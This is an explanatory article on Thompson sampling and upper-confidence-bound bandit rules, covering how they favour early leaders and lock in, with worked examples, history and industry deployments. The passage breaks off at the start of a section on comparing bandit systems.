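# Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound bandits in systems that serve real users, and how they concentrate on early leaders

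## What is a bandit rule, and what does it mean for one to favour an early leader?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone must repeatedly choose one of several options. Each option pays off at an unknown average rate, and the only way to learn that rate is to try the option. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. A bandit rule is a procedure for making each choice using the results so far. Websites use such rules to choose headlines and advertisements, and medical researchers use them to allocate patients to treatments.

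The two standard families of bandit rule are Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data. A UCB rule adds a bonus to each option's average, larger for options with few trials, and picks the option with the highest total. Both send more and more people to whichever option looks best so far. That is usually why people use them, but an option can also look best early on through luck.

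### One website, two messages

Suppose a website can greet each visitor with message A or message B, and its owner wants as many clicks as possible. The true click rate is 10% for A and 8% for B, but the owner knows neither number. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses nearly the same example, in which a news site chooses a headline for each reader.

Each message is an arm, one of the options a rule can give to a person. Each visit counts as one participant. The reward is the measured outcome of one assignment, here 1 for a click and 0 for no click. An arm's gap is how far its true average reward falls below that of the best arm, so B has a gap of 2 percentage points. The horizon is the number of participants over which the rule runs, say 10,000.

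Regret is the total reward lost compared with giving everyone the best arm from the start. If μ(a) is the true average reward of arm a, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the arms that successive participants get, then the regret over a horizon T is

R(T) = T × μ(best arm) − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

In the example, each visitor who sees B adds 0.02 to regret, and each visitor who sees A adds nothing. Showing everyone A yields 1,000 clicks on average, while showing everyone B yields 800, a regret of 200. Regret depends on the true rates, so the owner cannot compute it from the site's log. Researchers use it in theory and in simulations, where they set the rates.

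The textbook version of the problem assumes that the site observes only what a visitor does with the message shown, not what the same visitor would have done with the other one. It also assumes that the arms' true averages do not change over time and that visitors behave like independent draws from one fixed population. When the averages do change, because the audience shifts or a message goes stale, the setting is called non-stationary.

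The textbook rule is also updated with each outcome before the next person arrives, which often doesn't happen in real systems. Many update the rule only once an hour or once a day, so they assign a whole batch of participants before using any of their results. Feedback can also be delayed, as when a shopper sees an advertisement today and buys a few days later. *The Queue Method*, by Mandel, Liu and colleagues, lists delay first among the ways real problems differ from the standard one. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) describes a bandit built for late yes-or-no outcomes like this, which the online retailer JD.com runs on its experimentation platform.

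### Two ways to waste visitors

The simplest policy, the greedy rule, shows every visitor whichever message has the higher click rate so far and never explores on purpose. Its weakness is that only the leader collects new data. If A's first few visitors happen not to click, A falls behind, nobody sees it again, and its low average never changes.

The opposite policy is to always pick each visitor's message at random. Half the visitors see B, so the site loses 100 clicks over the horizon. The ten-thousandth visitor is as likely to get the worse message as the first, even though there is little doubt from the record by then about which message is worse.

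*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that shows both kinds of waste. The first arm has 600 successes in 1,000 trials, the second has 400 in 1,000, and the third has 2 in 5. A greedy rule will keep picking the first arm almost indefinitely, since one more success or failure hardly moves an average built on 1,000 trials. But five trials are too few to estimate the third arm's true rate well, and it could be above 60%. Exploring at random would test the third arm, but it would assign just as many participants to the second, which has almost no chance of being the best. A rule does better if it explores arms that could plausibly be the best, and Thompson sampling and UCB rules do this in different ways.

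### How a bandit differs from an A/B test

Many websites handle the same choice with an A/B test. The owner fixes a split in advance, usually half and half, runs the test for a set number of visitors, and then shows the winner to everyone else. It is hard to know how long to run the test. In the example, a test with 200 visitors per message loses only about 4 clicks while it runs. But the worse message, B, wins roughly one time in four, and the site then shows it to the remaining 9,600 people, so the average regret is about 50 clicks. With 2,000 visitors per message, B wins only a little over 1% of the time, but average regret is still above 40 because 2,000 people saw B during the test. A test of about 1,000 visitors per message does best, with an average regret of around 30. To work out that length, though, the owner would need to know the gap between the messages' click rates before running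 the test.

Slivkins analyses this procedure under the name "explore-first". Ignoring logarithmic factors, his best general guarantee for its regret grows like T^(2/3), where T is the horizon. The guarantee for rules that adjust their exploration as results come in grows like the square root of T. With a million participants, these growth terms are 10,000 and 1,000, before constant factors.

The A/B test loses clicks but collects good data on both messages. A bandit rule with low regret gives few participants to the weaker arms and so estimates them badly. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, describe this as an unavoidable trade-off when the gap is large. The two designs also differ in purpose. An A/B test leads to a decision, whereas in the bandit problem, as the statistician Herbert Robbins put it in 1952, "there is no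 terminal decision to make", and the whole question is how to allocate the sample. Bandit rules are therefore not designed to produce data that can be read as if it came from an A/B test.

### Origins

The idea began in medicine. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, showed how to calculate, from small samples, the probability that one treatment is better than another. He proposed giving each treatment to a fraction of patients that depends on this probability and keeping the fraction fixed "until more evidence may be utilized", so patients would be assigned in batches. The cancer statistician Don Berry quotes the passage in an interview with Stangl, Inoue and Irony (2012), *Celebrating 70*. Thompson granted that the method was not the best possible, but expected "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

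Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gave the problem its modern form. A player has two coins of unknown bias and wins a dollar for every head. Picking one coin at random and staying with it can lose up to 50 cents a toss on average, compared with always tossing the better coin. Staying after a head and switching after a tail cuts the worst case to about 17 cents in the long run. Robbins then described a rule whose loss per toss shrinks to zero. The player tosses the leading coin except at rare times, fixed beforehand, when they must toss a particular coin regardless of the results so far. Bandit designs have included deliberate trials of options that look worse ever since.

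*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) traces what followed. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Robbins introduced regret and found the slowest rate at which it can grow. A simplified form of their method became the UCB rule that Peter Auer and colleagues popularised in 2002. Thompson's idea stayed obscure until around 2010, when Scott (2010), in *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, presented it at Google as "randomized probability matching", and Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li at Yahoo found it highly competitive on simulated and real data. Chapelle and Li's paper, *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, called it "surprisingly unpopular in the literature". *Thompson Sampling: An Asymptotically Optimal Finite Time Analysis* (2012) then proved the rule optimal in the long run for yes-or-no rewards, a question open since 1933.

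### Three ways to end up with a favourite

Suppose the website's owner finds that the rule gave message A to 9,500 of the first 10,000 visitors. That figure alone could mean three different things.

A may really be the better message, in which case the rule has worked as intended. When one arm is clearly better than the others, a good rule assigns it a share of participants that approaches 100% as the number of participants grows.

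The two messages may also be equally good, in which case the rule has settled on an arbitrary favourite. No visitor has lost anything, since regret is zero for any split between equal arms. How often this happens depends on the rule. Kalvit and Zeevi simulated two identical arms 20,000 times, with 10,000 participants in each run. UCB1, the standard UCB rule, split the participants close to evenly in most runs. Under Thompson sampling, an arm's share could be anything from almost none to almost all. The harm comes later, when somebody takes the lopsided split as evidence that A is better. The arms can also be harmed if they are people, such as equally able workers on a platform who get very unequal amounts of work.

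The remaining possibility is that B is the better message and A got ahead because B had an unlucky start, the rule began with a bad assumption, or the audience changed temporarily. When a rule gives nearly all participants to an inferior arm like this, it is called lock-in. Each of the 9,500 people who saw A then lost, on average, the difference in value between the two messages.

The log is weak evidence of which of these happened, because in each case the rule collected only 500 observations of B. For a click rate near 8%, a sample that size gives an estimate accurate only to within two or three percentage points. Later sections discuss the three cases separately.

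When the gap between two arms is small, the distinction between an arbitrary favourite and lock-in is unclear. Kalvit and Zeevi explain that telling two arms apart takes roughly 1/gap² participants, which is about 2,500 for a gap of 2 percentage points and about 250,000 for a gap of 0.2 points. A site with 10,000 visitors is far too small to detect the smaller gap, but showing everyone the worse message would lose only 20 clicks. Regret is hardest to avoid when the gap is close to 1 divided by the square root of the horizon, which is 1 percentage point here. At that size the rule may well fail to find the better arm in time, and the loss can reach 100 clicks.

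### Permanent and practical lock-in

Lock-in is permanent when the rule tries the better arm a finite number of times and then never again, however long it runs. Regret then grows by the full gap with every further participant. The greedy rule can end up like this. So can the Gittins index, a method from 1979 that maximises total reward when each later reward counts for a little less than the one before. Qu and colleagues point out that it may try the best arm only finitely many times, which violates a principle they credit to Robbins, that any procedure aiming at the highest long-run average must try every arm infinitely often. This is still sensible under the index's own objective, because rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing.

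Lock-in is practical when the rule would eventually return to the better arm but the horizon runs out first. For example, if a rule shows the better message to only one visitor in a thousand after a bad start, the next 10,000 visitors give that message about ten trials and, at a click rate of 10%, about one click, which is far too little to overturn the leader. A theorem may guarantee that the rule recovers as the number of participants goes to infinity, but that guarantee doesn't help this site. Whether a rule avoids practical lock-in depends on how fast it recovers relative to the number of people it will serve, so the same rule can be safe on a site with ten million visitors and get stuck in a trial with three hundred patients.

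## How do Thompson sampling and UCB rules choose for the next participant?

Suppose a homework site is testing two hints for the same maths problem. So far, three of the five students who saw hint A solved the problem, and one of the five who saw hint B did. For the next student, a greedy rule picks A. Thompson sampling picks A with a probability of about 88% and otherwise picks B. UCB1 is certain to pick A, but if A's success rate stays at 60%, it will go back to B after eight more students.

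### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling needs a probability distribution for each arm's true average reward. For yes-or-no rewards, the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The height of its curve at x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1−x)^(β−1). The distribution's mean is α/(α+β), and it gets narrower as α+β grows. Beta(1,1) is flat, so starting with it makes every success rate equally likely before there is any data.

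Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, set out the rule like this:

1. Start every arm at Beta(1,1).
2. When a participant arrives, draw one random number from each arm's current distribution.
3. Assign the arm with the highest draw.
4. After a success, add 1 to that arm's α. After a failure, add 1 to its β. Leave the other arms as they were.

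An arm with S successes and F failures therefore has the posterior distribution Beta(S+1, F+1). The update is this simple because the probability of those results at a true rate of x is proportional to x^S × (1−x)^F, which has the same form as a Beta density.

In the example, A has the posterior Beta(4,3), with a mean of 4/7 (0.57), and B has Beta(2,5), with a mean of 2/7 (0.29). Five trials leave each posterior with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the two curves overlap and B's draw is sometimes higher than A's.

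Thompson sampling chooses hint B with probability equal to the posterior probability that B has the higher success rate. The site draws a success rate for each hint from that hint's posterior and shows the hint with the higher draw, so B is chosen exactly as often as the posteriors make it the better hint. The site never has to calculate this probability. The same reasoning works for any number of arms.

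With counts this small, the chance that B's rate is higher can be worked out by hand. When a and b are whole numbers, Beta(a,b) is the distribution of the a-th smallest of a+b−1 independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. So A's rate behaves like the fourth smallest of six such numbers, and B's like the second smallest of another six. If all twelve numbers are sorted from smallest to largest, B's rate is higher when the fourth A number comes before the second B number.

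- There are 924 equally likely ways to order six As and six Bs.
- In 28 of them the line starts with four As.
- In another 84, exactly one B comes before the fourth A. That B can be in 4 places, and the numbers after the fourth A can fall in 21 orders.

The total is 112 out of 924, which is 4/33 or 12.1%.

Russo and colleagues warn that step 2 is often misread as drawing a plausible outcome for each hint, when it draws a plausible success rate. Simulating one student per hint instead, and breaking ties with a coin flip, would give B to about 36% of students at this point. That share would hardly fall with more data. If the true rates were 0.6 and 0.2, B would still go to 30% of students after a million of them, because a single simulated student's outcome is just as random however well the site knows the rates.

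Some rewards, such as a quiz score between 0 and 1, are not yes or no. Agrawal and Goyal randomly convert each of these to a success or a failure. A score of 0.7 counts as a success with probability 0.7 and as a failure otherwise. This keeps each arm's average reward the same and lets the rest of the rule run unchanged.

### UCB1

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1 for rewards between 0 and 1. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of lecture slides, credits the formula to a 1995 paper by Agrawal (a different one). The rule first assigns every arm once. After that, it gives each participant the arm with the highest score, where

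score = observed average + √(2 ln(t) / n).

Here t is the total number of assignments so far and n is the number to that arm. The square root is the exploration bonus, which shrinks as an arm gets more trials and grows slowly while other arms get them.

The bonus comes from a standard inequality, the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. The chance that the average of *n* rewards falls short of the true average by *a* or more is at most e^(−2na²). Substituting the bonus for *a* gives e^(−4 ln t), which is 1/t⁴. After ten students, the chance that a hint's score is below its true success rate is at most 1 in 10,000 for any given number of trials of that hint.

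After ten students, both hints have the same bonus, √(2 × 2.303 / 5) = 0.960, so UCB picks A for the next student because A has the higher average. The table shows what happens if every later student gets A and A's average stays at 0.6.

| Students so far | Trials of A | Trials of B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.6 + 0.960 = 1.560 | 0.2 + 0.960 = 1.160 |
| 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.6 + 0.766 = 1.366 | 0.2 + 1.027 = 1.227 |
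| 17 | 12 | 5 | 0.6 + 0.687 = 1.287 | 0.2 + 1.065 = 1.265 |
| 18 | 13 | 5 | 0.6 + 0.667 = 1.267 | 0.2 + 1.075 = 1.275 |

After eight more students, B has the higher score, so the nineteenth student gets B. (Thirteen yes-or-no results can't average exactly 0.6, so in practice the switch would come a little earlier or later.) If that student fails, B's score drops to 1.16 and the rule returns to A. If the student succeeds, B's score rises to 1.32 and the next student also gets B.

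Auer and colleagues use the bonus to limit how often UCB1 picks an inferior arm. UCB1 can pick one only if the best arm's average is too low by more than its bonus, the inferior arm's average is too high by more than its bonus, or the inferior arm's bonus is more than half the gap between the two arms' true means. The first two errors are rare, and the third condition no longer holds once the inferior arm has had 8 ln(T)/gap² trials, where T is the horizon. On average, an inferior arm therefore gets at most that many trials plus a small constant.

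For the website in the previous section, with a gap of 2 percentage points and 10,000 visitors, that limit is about 184,000 trials. This is more than the total number of visitors, so the limit isn't useful here.

### Smaller bonuses

UCB1's bonus is large because it has to be valid for any rewards between 0 and 1. In the example it gives A a score of 1.56, although a success rate can't exceed 1. Auer and colleagues also tried UCB1-Tuned, which accounts for how much an arm's rewards vary. Its bonus is √(ln(t)/n × v), where v is an upper estimate of the arm's variance, capped at 1/4, the largest variance a yes-or-no reward can have. Both hints in the example reach the cap, so the bonus is 0.34 instead of 0.96, and UCB1-Tuned would return to B after 128 more students instead of 8.

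In simulations of seven bandit problems, each with 100,000 participants, UCB1-Tuned did substantially better than UCB1 nearly every time, but Auer and colleagues could not prove a limit on its regret.

KL-UCB is a later rule that does have such a proof. It replaces the added bonus with a direct question about each arm: what is the highest true rate that the results don't rule out? As defined in *Thompson Sampling*, the 2012 optimality proof, an arm's score is the largest x for which

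n × K(average, x) ≤ ln(t) + ln(ln(T)).

K(p, x) = p ln(p/x) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−x)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data from a coin with bias p can be distinguished from data from a coin with bias x. With a horizon of 10,000, KL-UCB scores the two hints at 0.98 and 0.82, both possible success rates.

The difference between UCB1 and KL-UCB matters most when rewards are rare, as clicks usually are. For a message with 500 trials and an 8% click rate at the end of a run of 10,000 visitors, UCB1 adds 19 percentage points to the average, nearly ten times the gap in the website example. KL-UCB adds only about 7 points.

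Bayes-UCB combines the two approaches. It calculates a Beta posterior for each arm, as Thompson sampling does, but scores the arm by a high percentile of that posterior instead of a random draw. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a version that uses the 1−1/t quantile. After ten students, this is the 90th percentile, which is 0.80 for hint A and 0.51 for hint B.

### What the rules share and where they differ

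Under both Thompson sampling and UCB1, an arm can get trials because its average is high or because there is little data on it. Suppose the hints had the same success rates but ten times the data, 30 successes in 50 for A and 10 in 50 for B. Thompson sampling's chance of picking B would drop from 12% to about 1 in 50,000. UCB1 would still pick A, but it would go back to B after about 850 more students. Thompson sampling cuts back on a trailing arm much faster than UCB1, which is the better choice if the early results are representative but does more harm if they aren't.

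In the previous section's three-arm example, the third arm had only five trials, while the others had 1,000 each. Russo and colleagues calculate that Thompson sampling would pick the first, second and third arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. UCB1 would pick the third arm with certainty, because its bonus is 1.74, compared with 0.12 for each of the others. If that arm's average stayed at 0.4, UCB1 would give it about 140 participants in a row before returning to the first arm.

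Thompson sampling chooses at random, while UCB1 always makes the same choice from the same data, apart from ties. If the chance of picking B stayed at 12%, Thompson sampling would give B to about one of the next eight students on average, with a 36% chance of giving it to none of them. If the site updated the rule only after a batch of 100 students, Thompson sampling would show B to about 12 of them and UCB1 to none, because UCB1 would repeat its choice until the update.

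The rules also differ in how they treat an arm that has hardly been tried. A UCB score is designed to be optimistic, so it is nearly always above the arm's true average. *Thompson Sampling* points out that a Thompson draw falls below the true average about half the time, even when the arm's posterior is narrow and centred in the right place. Agrawal and Goyal give an extreme case, in which one arm has had many trials and the best arm has had none. The untried arm's draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the well-known arm wins with a probability close to its own success rate. If that rate is 90%, the untried arm has only about a 10% chance of getting the next participant under Thompson sampling, whereas UCB1 would have tried it at the start.

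### Thompson sampling as restrained greed

UCB1 balances earning and learning explicitly, by adding an exploration bonus to each arm's average reward. Thompson sampling has no separate terms for the two, but Qu and colleagues showed in 2025 that, with two arms, it makes the same choices as a greedy rule held back by a penalty.

Let x be the expected reward from the next participant. It depends on how the rule splits its probability between the arms, and always picking the leader makes it as high as possible. Let c be the expected reward from the better arm if someone could identify it. Thompson sampling picks the x that minimises

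(c − x)² + νx.

The first term pushes towards the leader, and the second, a penalty on expected reward, pushes away from it. The second term's strength is ν = Cov(θ₁ − θ₂, sign(θ₁ − θ₂)), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the arms' true averages and the covariance is taken over the posterior.

For the two hints, c is 0.587 and the penalty strength ν is 0.100. The formula is lowest at x = c − ν/2 = 0.537, which is the x that results from showing A with probability 29/33 and B with probability 4/33. Always showing A would give an x of 0.571. Thompson sampling therefore lowers the eleventh student's chance of success by about 0.035 in order to keep testing B.

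Qu and colleagues show that ν is the product of two quantities. The first is the doubt about which arm is better, which ranges from 0 when there is no doubt to 1 at even odds, and is 0.43 here. The second is the average loss from choosing the wrong arm. If A is better, it is better by 0.34 on average, and if B is better, by 0.13, so the average loss is 0.23. The penalty shifts the choice away from the leader more strongly when the doubt or the average loss is larger.

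Doubt about which arm is better is not in itself a good reason to try the trailing arm, though, and Qu and colleagues find Thompson sampling too cautious in this respect. They compare it with a benchmark rule that minimises the sum of squared expected losses over all future participants. Unlike Thompson sampling, the benchmark takes into account how much each assignment would teach.

In one example, the leader has a posterior mean of 1 and a variance of 100, while the trailing arm has a mean of −1 and a variance of 0.01. Picking the leader gives a higher expected reward and more information. Thompson sampling still picks the trailing arm 42% of the time, because there is a 42% posterior probability that the leader is actually worse. In another example, the leader has 4 successes in 7 trials and the other arm has 6 in 12. The benchmark stops trying the second arm for a while, but Thompson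 sampling keeps giving it about 39% of participants.

Thompson sampling can also try the less familiar arm too rarely. Suppose one arm's average is known exactly and the other's is uncertain, with a posterior mean slightly below the known value. Trying the uncertain arm gives up very little on average and may reveal something better. The benchmark always tries it when its mean is less than 0.276 standard deviations below the known value, but at 0.2 standard deviations below, Thompson sampling tries it only 42% of the time.

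Qu and colleagues also simulated two arms with yes-or-no rewards, starting from Beta(1,1). After 20 participants, the benchmark had 30% less regret than Thompson sampling. One round of a standard improvement method, which recalculates each choice assuming Thompson sampling will make all the later ones, closed about 90% of that gap. The calculation uses a large table of possible posteriors, which is manageable for two arms and 20 participants, so these results are weak evidence about a site with thousands of visitors.

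Multiplying ν by a constant doesn't work as a shortcut. For any constant other than 1, Qu and colleagues found a prior under which the rule commits permanently to one arm while the other could still be better.

### Choosing for each person

Both rules as described treat all participants alike. A contextual bandit instead uses what the site knows about each person, such as a student's grade or past mistakes, because different hints may suit different students. The site fits a model that predicts the reward from the person's details and the arm. Thompson sampling then draws a model from the posterior over models and assigns the arm that model predicts is best for this person. A UCB version adds a bonus to each prediction, which is larger when there is little data on similar cases.

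Thompson draws are not optimistic, which can leave errors uncorrected. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) explains that if most of the posterior underestimates a rarely tried arm, plain Thompson sampling may pick that arm too seldom to correct the error, even when rewards follow a simple linear model. The "feel-good" version gives extra weight to models that predict high rewards, so it tests optimistic predictions more often.

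Large systems often make predictions with complicated machine-learning models that give no posterior to draw from and no simple measure of uncertainty. In *RIE-Greedy*, Li, Kostyuk and colleagues (2026) always pick the arm with the best prediction. To explore, they rely on the randomness in how the model is fitted, particularly in the cross-validation step that decides how strongly to simplify it. They show that this is equivalent to Thompson sampling when there are two arms. They also report that it explored reliably in large-scale business settings compared with other methods, including one that picks an arm at random for a small fixed share of participants.

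## Where are these rules used, and what do they gain?

Companies use bandit rules mainly for small, frequent choices whose results they see quickly, such as which photo, advertisement or page layout to show. In published live tests, they have reported gains in clicks, watch time or revenue of between a fraction of a percent and about 5% over a fixed choice or their previous system.

### The parts of a deployed system

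One major short-form video platform uses Thompson sampling to choose thumbnails, the still images that viewers see before they play a video. Google engineers describe the system in *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Many creators upload short videos without choosing a thumbnail, and the platform used to show a fixed frame from the middle of each one. Now every such video has its own bandit, with a few frames as the arms and the video's viewers as the participants. The platform runs billions of these bandits, and each goes through the same steps:

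1. When a creator uploads a video, the system divides it into equal stretches and discards blurred or damaged frames. A model trained on successful thumbnails scores the rest, and the best frame from each stretch becomes an arm. A video has fewer than ten arms.
2. When the video is about to appear on someone's homepage, the server uses Thompson sampling to choose the frame.
3. The platform logs a success if the viewer watches for a sustained time, and a failure if they skip or ignore the video.
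4. The logs flow in small batches into running counts of views and successes. The server rebuilds each posterior from these counts at the next request.

The bandit acts only after a separate ranking system has decided which videos the viewer will see. Otherwise a frame could seem to perform well just because the ranking system had favoured its video.

Yelp, the business-review site, has a simpler and slower system. It uses Thompson sampling to choose photos for its advertisers, with one bandit per advertiser, and typically updates the bandits once a night. Ma (2022), in *Lessons from A/B Testing on Bandit Subjects*, explains that some advertisers have too many good photos for a bandit to test in a reasonable time, so another method first picks a short list. That list has to stay mostly the same from day to day, or the results collected so far become useless.

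The set of arms also changes over time. In the Yahoo news system that Chapelle and Li studied, editors picked about 20 stories at a time, and new stories replaced old ones. Old results can also expire. Yelp keeps data only for a limited period, and the thumbnail system now weights recent results differently from older ones to adapt faster to changes in taste.

### Delayed feedback and the choice of rule

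Han and colleagues chose Thompson sampling over UCB because their logs take time to arrive. A UCB rule repeats its choice until the next update, so it would stop exploring just when traffic is heaviest. They did not test UCB on the platform, but Chapelle and Li had compared the two rules with delayed feedback in 2011.

The simulation had ten items, with true success rates drawn from a distribution centred on 50%. With each participant, a new item had a 1 in 1,000 chance of replacing one of the ten. The table gives the average regret after a million participants.

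| Participants between updates | Regret of UCB | Regret of Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 |
| 316 | 77,687 | 21,594 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 |

Waiting for 32 participants barely raised Thompson sampling's regret but raised UCB's by 17%. Long delays increased regret for both rules, but more for UCB. Even with no delay, UCB had 2.65 times the regret of Thompson sampling, so delay explains only part of the difference.

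Chapelle and Li tested the rules on advertising, using real pages, users and advertisements but clicks generated by a model. Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.8%, compared with 4.1% for the best version of LinUCB (a UCB rule that takes each person's details into account), 5.0% for the greedy rule and 32% for random choice. Most of the benefit therefore came from using past results, and deliberate exploration added a little more. They suggest that the greedy rule did well because the users and pages kept changing, which made it try different advertisements by accident.

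They also tested the rules on real clicks from Yahoo's front page. For a week in June 2009, Yahoo had shown randomly chosen stories to some visitors, producing 34 million records. To test a rule on such records, a researcher goes through them in order and counts only those in which the rule would have picked the story the visitor saw. Because the stories were random, this gives a fair estimate of how the rule would have done live. UCB did well when updates came every 10 minutes, but its click rate dropped significantly as the delay grew. With an hour's delay, Thompson sampling was significantly better than the other rules.

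A narrower posterior makes Thompson sampling explore less. In simulations this often lowered average regret over a limited horizon, but a few runs had very large regret. In Chapelle and Li's advertising test, a posterior with half the usual spread also did slightly better, with a regret of 3.7%. A company that looks only at average results could therefore choose a setting that occasionally produces very large regret.

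When the rule uses a large model to predict rewards, drawing from the posterior may also take too long, especially on a cheap phone. Meta had this problem when choosing the quality at which a phone uploads a video. Higher quality looks better, but the bigger file makes the upload more likely to fail. In *Distilled Thompson Sampling*, Namkoong, Daulton and Bakshy (2023) move the slow work to Meta's servers. After each batch, the servers update the posterior, work out what Thompson sampling would choose in many recorded situations, and train a small neural network to make the same choices with the same probabilities. The phone runs only the small network.

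On a set of video-upload data, training a neural network to imitate Thompson sampling cut the time per decision from 1.9 milliseconds to 0.17, with about the same reward. Namkoong and colleagues prove that, on average over the prior, errors in the imitation add up without compounding, even though the network's choices determine the data for the next update. In the 2026 journal version, they report that Meta uses the method in several video upload systems.

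### Why platforms with new items need to explore

A recommendation system predicts what people will like from how they responded in the past. A greedy system always shows the items with the highest predictions, which hurts new items most because they start with no data. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem on a short-form video platform with billions of users.

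An ordinary A/B test misses most of the benefit of exploration. Suppose half the users get a system that explores and half get one that doesn't. Only the first group sees the extra unpromising videos, but when one turns out to be good, the platform starts recommending it to both groups, so the test makes exploration look worse than it is.

Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users, for example by giving 5% of users their own 5% of the videos. In one of the two groups, the system reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had collected a set number of positive responses, it was no longer eligible for these slots and had to succeed without them. In the group with reserved slots, 119% more videos than in the other got over 100 positive responses within the following week, and 58% more got over 1,000. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed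 10,000 responses, with similar increases at 1 million and 10 million.

These figures count successful videos, and a separate test looked at viewers. For four weeks, the platform hid a random share of all videos from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time and with the share of videos hidden. Su and colleagues infer, without having tested it directly, that a larger supply of discoverable videos would make viewers more satisfied, though they note that the benefit might level off.

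Splitting the videos has its own drawback, because both groups then have a smaller supply and the results may not carry over exactly to the full platform. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a test in which every group had the same recommendation system, but some groups could see videos and posts from fewer creators. People in those groups finished 19% fewer of the new stories shown to them.

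How much a system explores a new item also depends on the item's prior. Roblox, a gaming platform, sets this prior so that each new item has a chosen probability of beating the current leader, as Zhao (2026) describes in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*.

### Gains in live tests

Two more companies published live results in 2026. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler et al., 2026) describes how the retailer Target used LinUCB to arrange product recommendations on its pages. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (Agrawal, Bhattacharjee et al., 2026) describes how Dream11, an Indian fantasy-sports company, used a UCB rule to set the sizes of the contests it offers. The table lists them with the three systems already described.

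| Use | Rule | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnails (Han and colleagues) | Thompson sampling | Default middle frame | +1.72% satisfied click-through |
| Upload quality at Meta (Namkoong and colleagues) | Imitation of Thompson sampling | Existing upload policies | +0.27% to +1.1% watch time |
| Video ranking at Google (Su and colleagues) | Thompson sampling on a neural network | Existing ranking system | +1.2% to +2.6% positive responses to new videos |
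| Page layout at Target (Rath and colleagues) | LinUCB | One fixed order | +4.9% click-through on the web, +2.4% in the app |
| Contests at Dream11 (Agrawal and colleagues) | Bayesian UCB | Existing set of contests | +0.42% revenue |

In every case the company ran the A/B test itself, and its employees wrote or co-wrote the paper. Companies publish successes more readily than failures, so these figures probably overstate what a typical company would gain.

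Target's test ran for almost two weeks on 30% of traffic, with half of that traffic in the control group. The rule chose and ordered seven of 18 groups of recommendations, using details of the product and the visitor. The control group saw the same order whatever the product, so the 4.9% gain combines the value of learning with the value of tailoring the page. A greedy rule with the same information might have gained nearly as much.

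The thumbnail test provides better evidence that learning helped. "Satisfied" click-through is the company's own measure, which also counts watch time and reactions such as likes. Showing the candidate frames at random lowered it by 0.86% compared with the default frame. The candidates were worse than the default on average, so the gain came from finding the good ones. Using a better model to pick one fixed frame raised each measure by less than 0.1%. But the test didn't compare Thompson sampling with a greedy rule or with a short A/B test on each video.

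Only the Google ranking test compared a bandit with a system that was already learning from users' responses. It ran for six weeks with 0.3% of traffic in each group. Besides the gain for new videos, the number of satisfied daily users rose over the period, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The groups shared a pool of videos, so the test may have missed part of the benefit.

A live test may also understate the gain because a bandit learns more slowly from a small share of users. The thumbnail test began with roughly 5% of users, and Han and colleagues saw a further gain after giving the system to everyone. When they later tried better priors and a new way of weighting recent results, they gave the old version equal traffic to make the comparison fair. Together, the two changes added 0.11% to satisfied click-through, mostly on newly uploaded videos.

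A gain for the company may not benefit its users. Dream11 defines revenue as the total that users pay to enter contests, so its 0.42% increase means users staked more money. That test covered 6 million people, and the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). The number of daily users didn't change significantly. After Dream11 extended the system to all its users in May 2025, it reported a 0.51% increase in revenue.

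*Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) simulated advertising auctions. When both rules gave 18% of advertising space to new advertisers, UCB earned about 25% more revenue than Thompson sampling. The winner's price in these auctions depends on the runner-up's score. UCB's exploration bonus raises the scores of losing advertisements, so the winners pay more.

### Choosing among language models

Companies that use AI language models often choose among several, some cheaper or faster and others more capable. The best choice depends on the request, and the company sees only the chosen model's answer, so this is a bandit problem with models as arms. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a system that chooses with LinUCB, fitting a separate prediction for each model from the wording and meaning of the request. The system first trains on requests with results from every model, then adjusts after each live request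 using feedback on the chosen model alone. Operators can add new models as they come out, which raises the same problem as new videos on a video platform.

### Comparing a new bandit with an old one

Companies also need to test changes to their existing bandit systems, which is harder than running an ordinary A/B test. Yelp ran into two problems when it wanted to test a new way to shortlist advertisers' photos.

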